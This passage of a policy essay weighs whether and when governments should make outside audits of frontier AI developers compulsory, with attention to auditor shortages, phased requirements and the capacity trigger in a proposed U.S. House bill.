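Some of these problems are less likely with leading AI developers, because there are only a few of them and a regulator can use spending and computing power to determine which ones a law covers. But the White House Accord lets companies decide what their auditors will examine, much as employers were free to decide whether the law applied to them. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better, because it sets the subject of each audit and guarantees access.

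### When to make audits compulsory

Some people want governments to make audits compulsory soon, arguing that the requirement would create auditors. Few firms will train staff for work that developers can cancel at any time, but a law requiring yearly audits would give auditing firms predictable income. The Transparency Coalition expects that licensing could make Virginia a good place to start an auditing company. Requiring developers to give access would also let auditors practise on real training runs. If governments wait until there are enough auditors, they may wait forever, because developers that dislike audits have no reason to help the field grow.

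The opposing argument is that requiring audits creates demand for reports, whether or not anybody can do the work well. Facing a deadline and a shortage of experts, developers would hire whoever was available, and new firms would compete on price and speed. The auditors might check that documents exist without finding out whether the safeguards work. Such an audit could be worse than none if customers and politicians relied on it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, arguing that its obligations form a sequence with "unstated prerequisites", although they read as a list. Outside audits are among the requirements that depend on those earlier steps.

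Evidence from 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, which no federal rule required, shows that demand can bring in money quickly, but also that the money may go to a firm with other business to protect. New York's requirement produced few useful audits, though unclear scope, poor access to data and weak enforcement seem to explain this better than a lack of auditors, and a later start date would not have fixed those faults.

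Phasing in the requirements could meet much of the objection. Governments could first require developers to keep records, report incidents and disclose what access they gave to any auditor, which would take few new experts. Compliance audits could come next, since accounting and security firms already do similar work. Judgements about whether a model is safe enough would come last, starting with the largest developers.

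The U.S. House bill already follows part of this order. Compliance audits would begin within a year of the law passing. Developers' deadline for assessments would be a year after the government first licensed an auditor "with capacity to accept an engagement". A federal watchdog would report to Congress every year on how many licensed auditors there are and whether they can meet demand.

This link to capacity is loose, because a single licensed auditor with room for one client would start the countdown to the deadline for every company covered. If six companies needed assessments and only two qualified teams existed a year later, four companies would have to break the law or accept a worse auditor. An administration that opposed assessments could also delay them indefinitely by licensing nobody.

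Congress could fix the first problem by extending the requirement to more companies as audit teams become available, starting with those whose models pose the greatest risk. It could fix the second by setting a final date after which every covered company must have an assessment. If there were still too few auditors by then, they could do narrower assessments and state what they had not examined. That would be more honest than calling an incomplete assessment a full one, and would keep some pressure on governments and developers to train more auditors.
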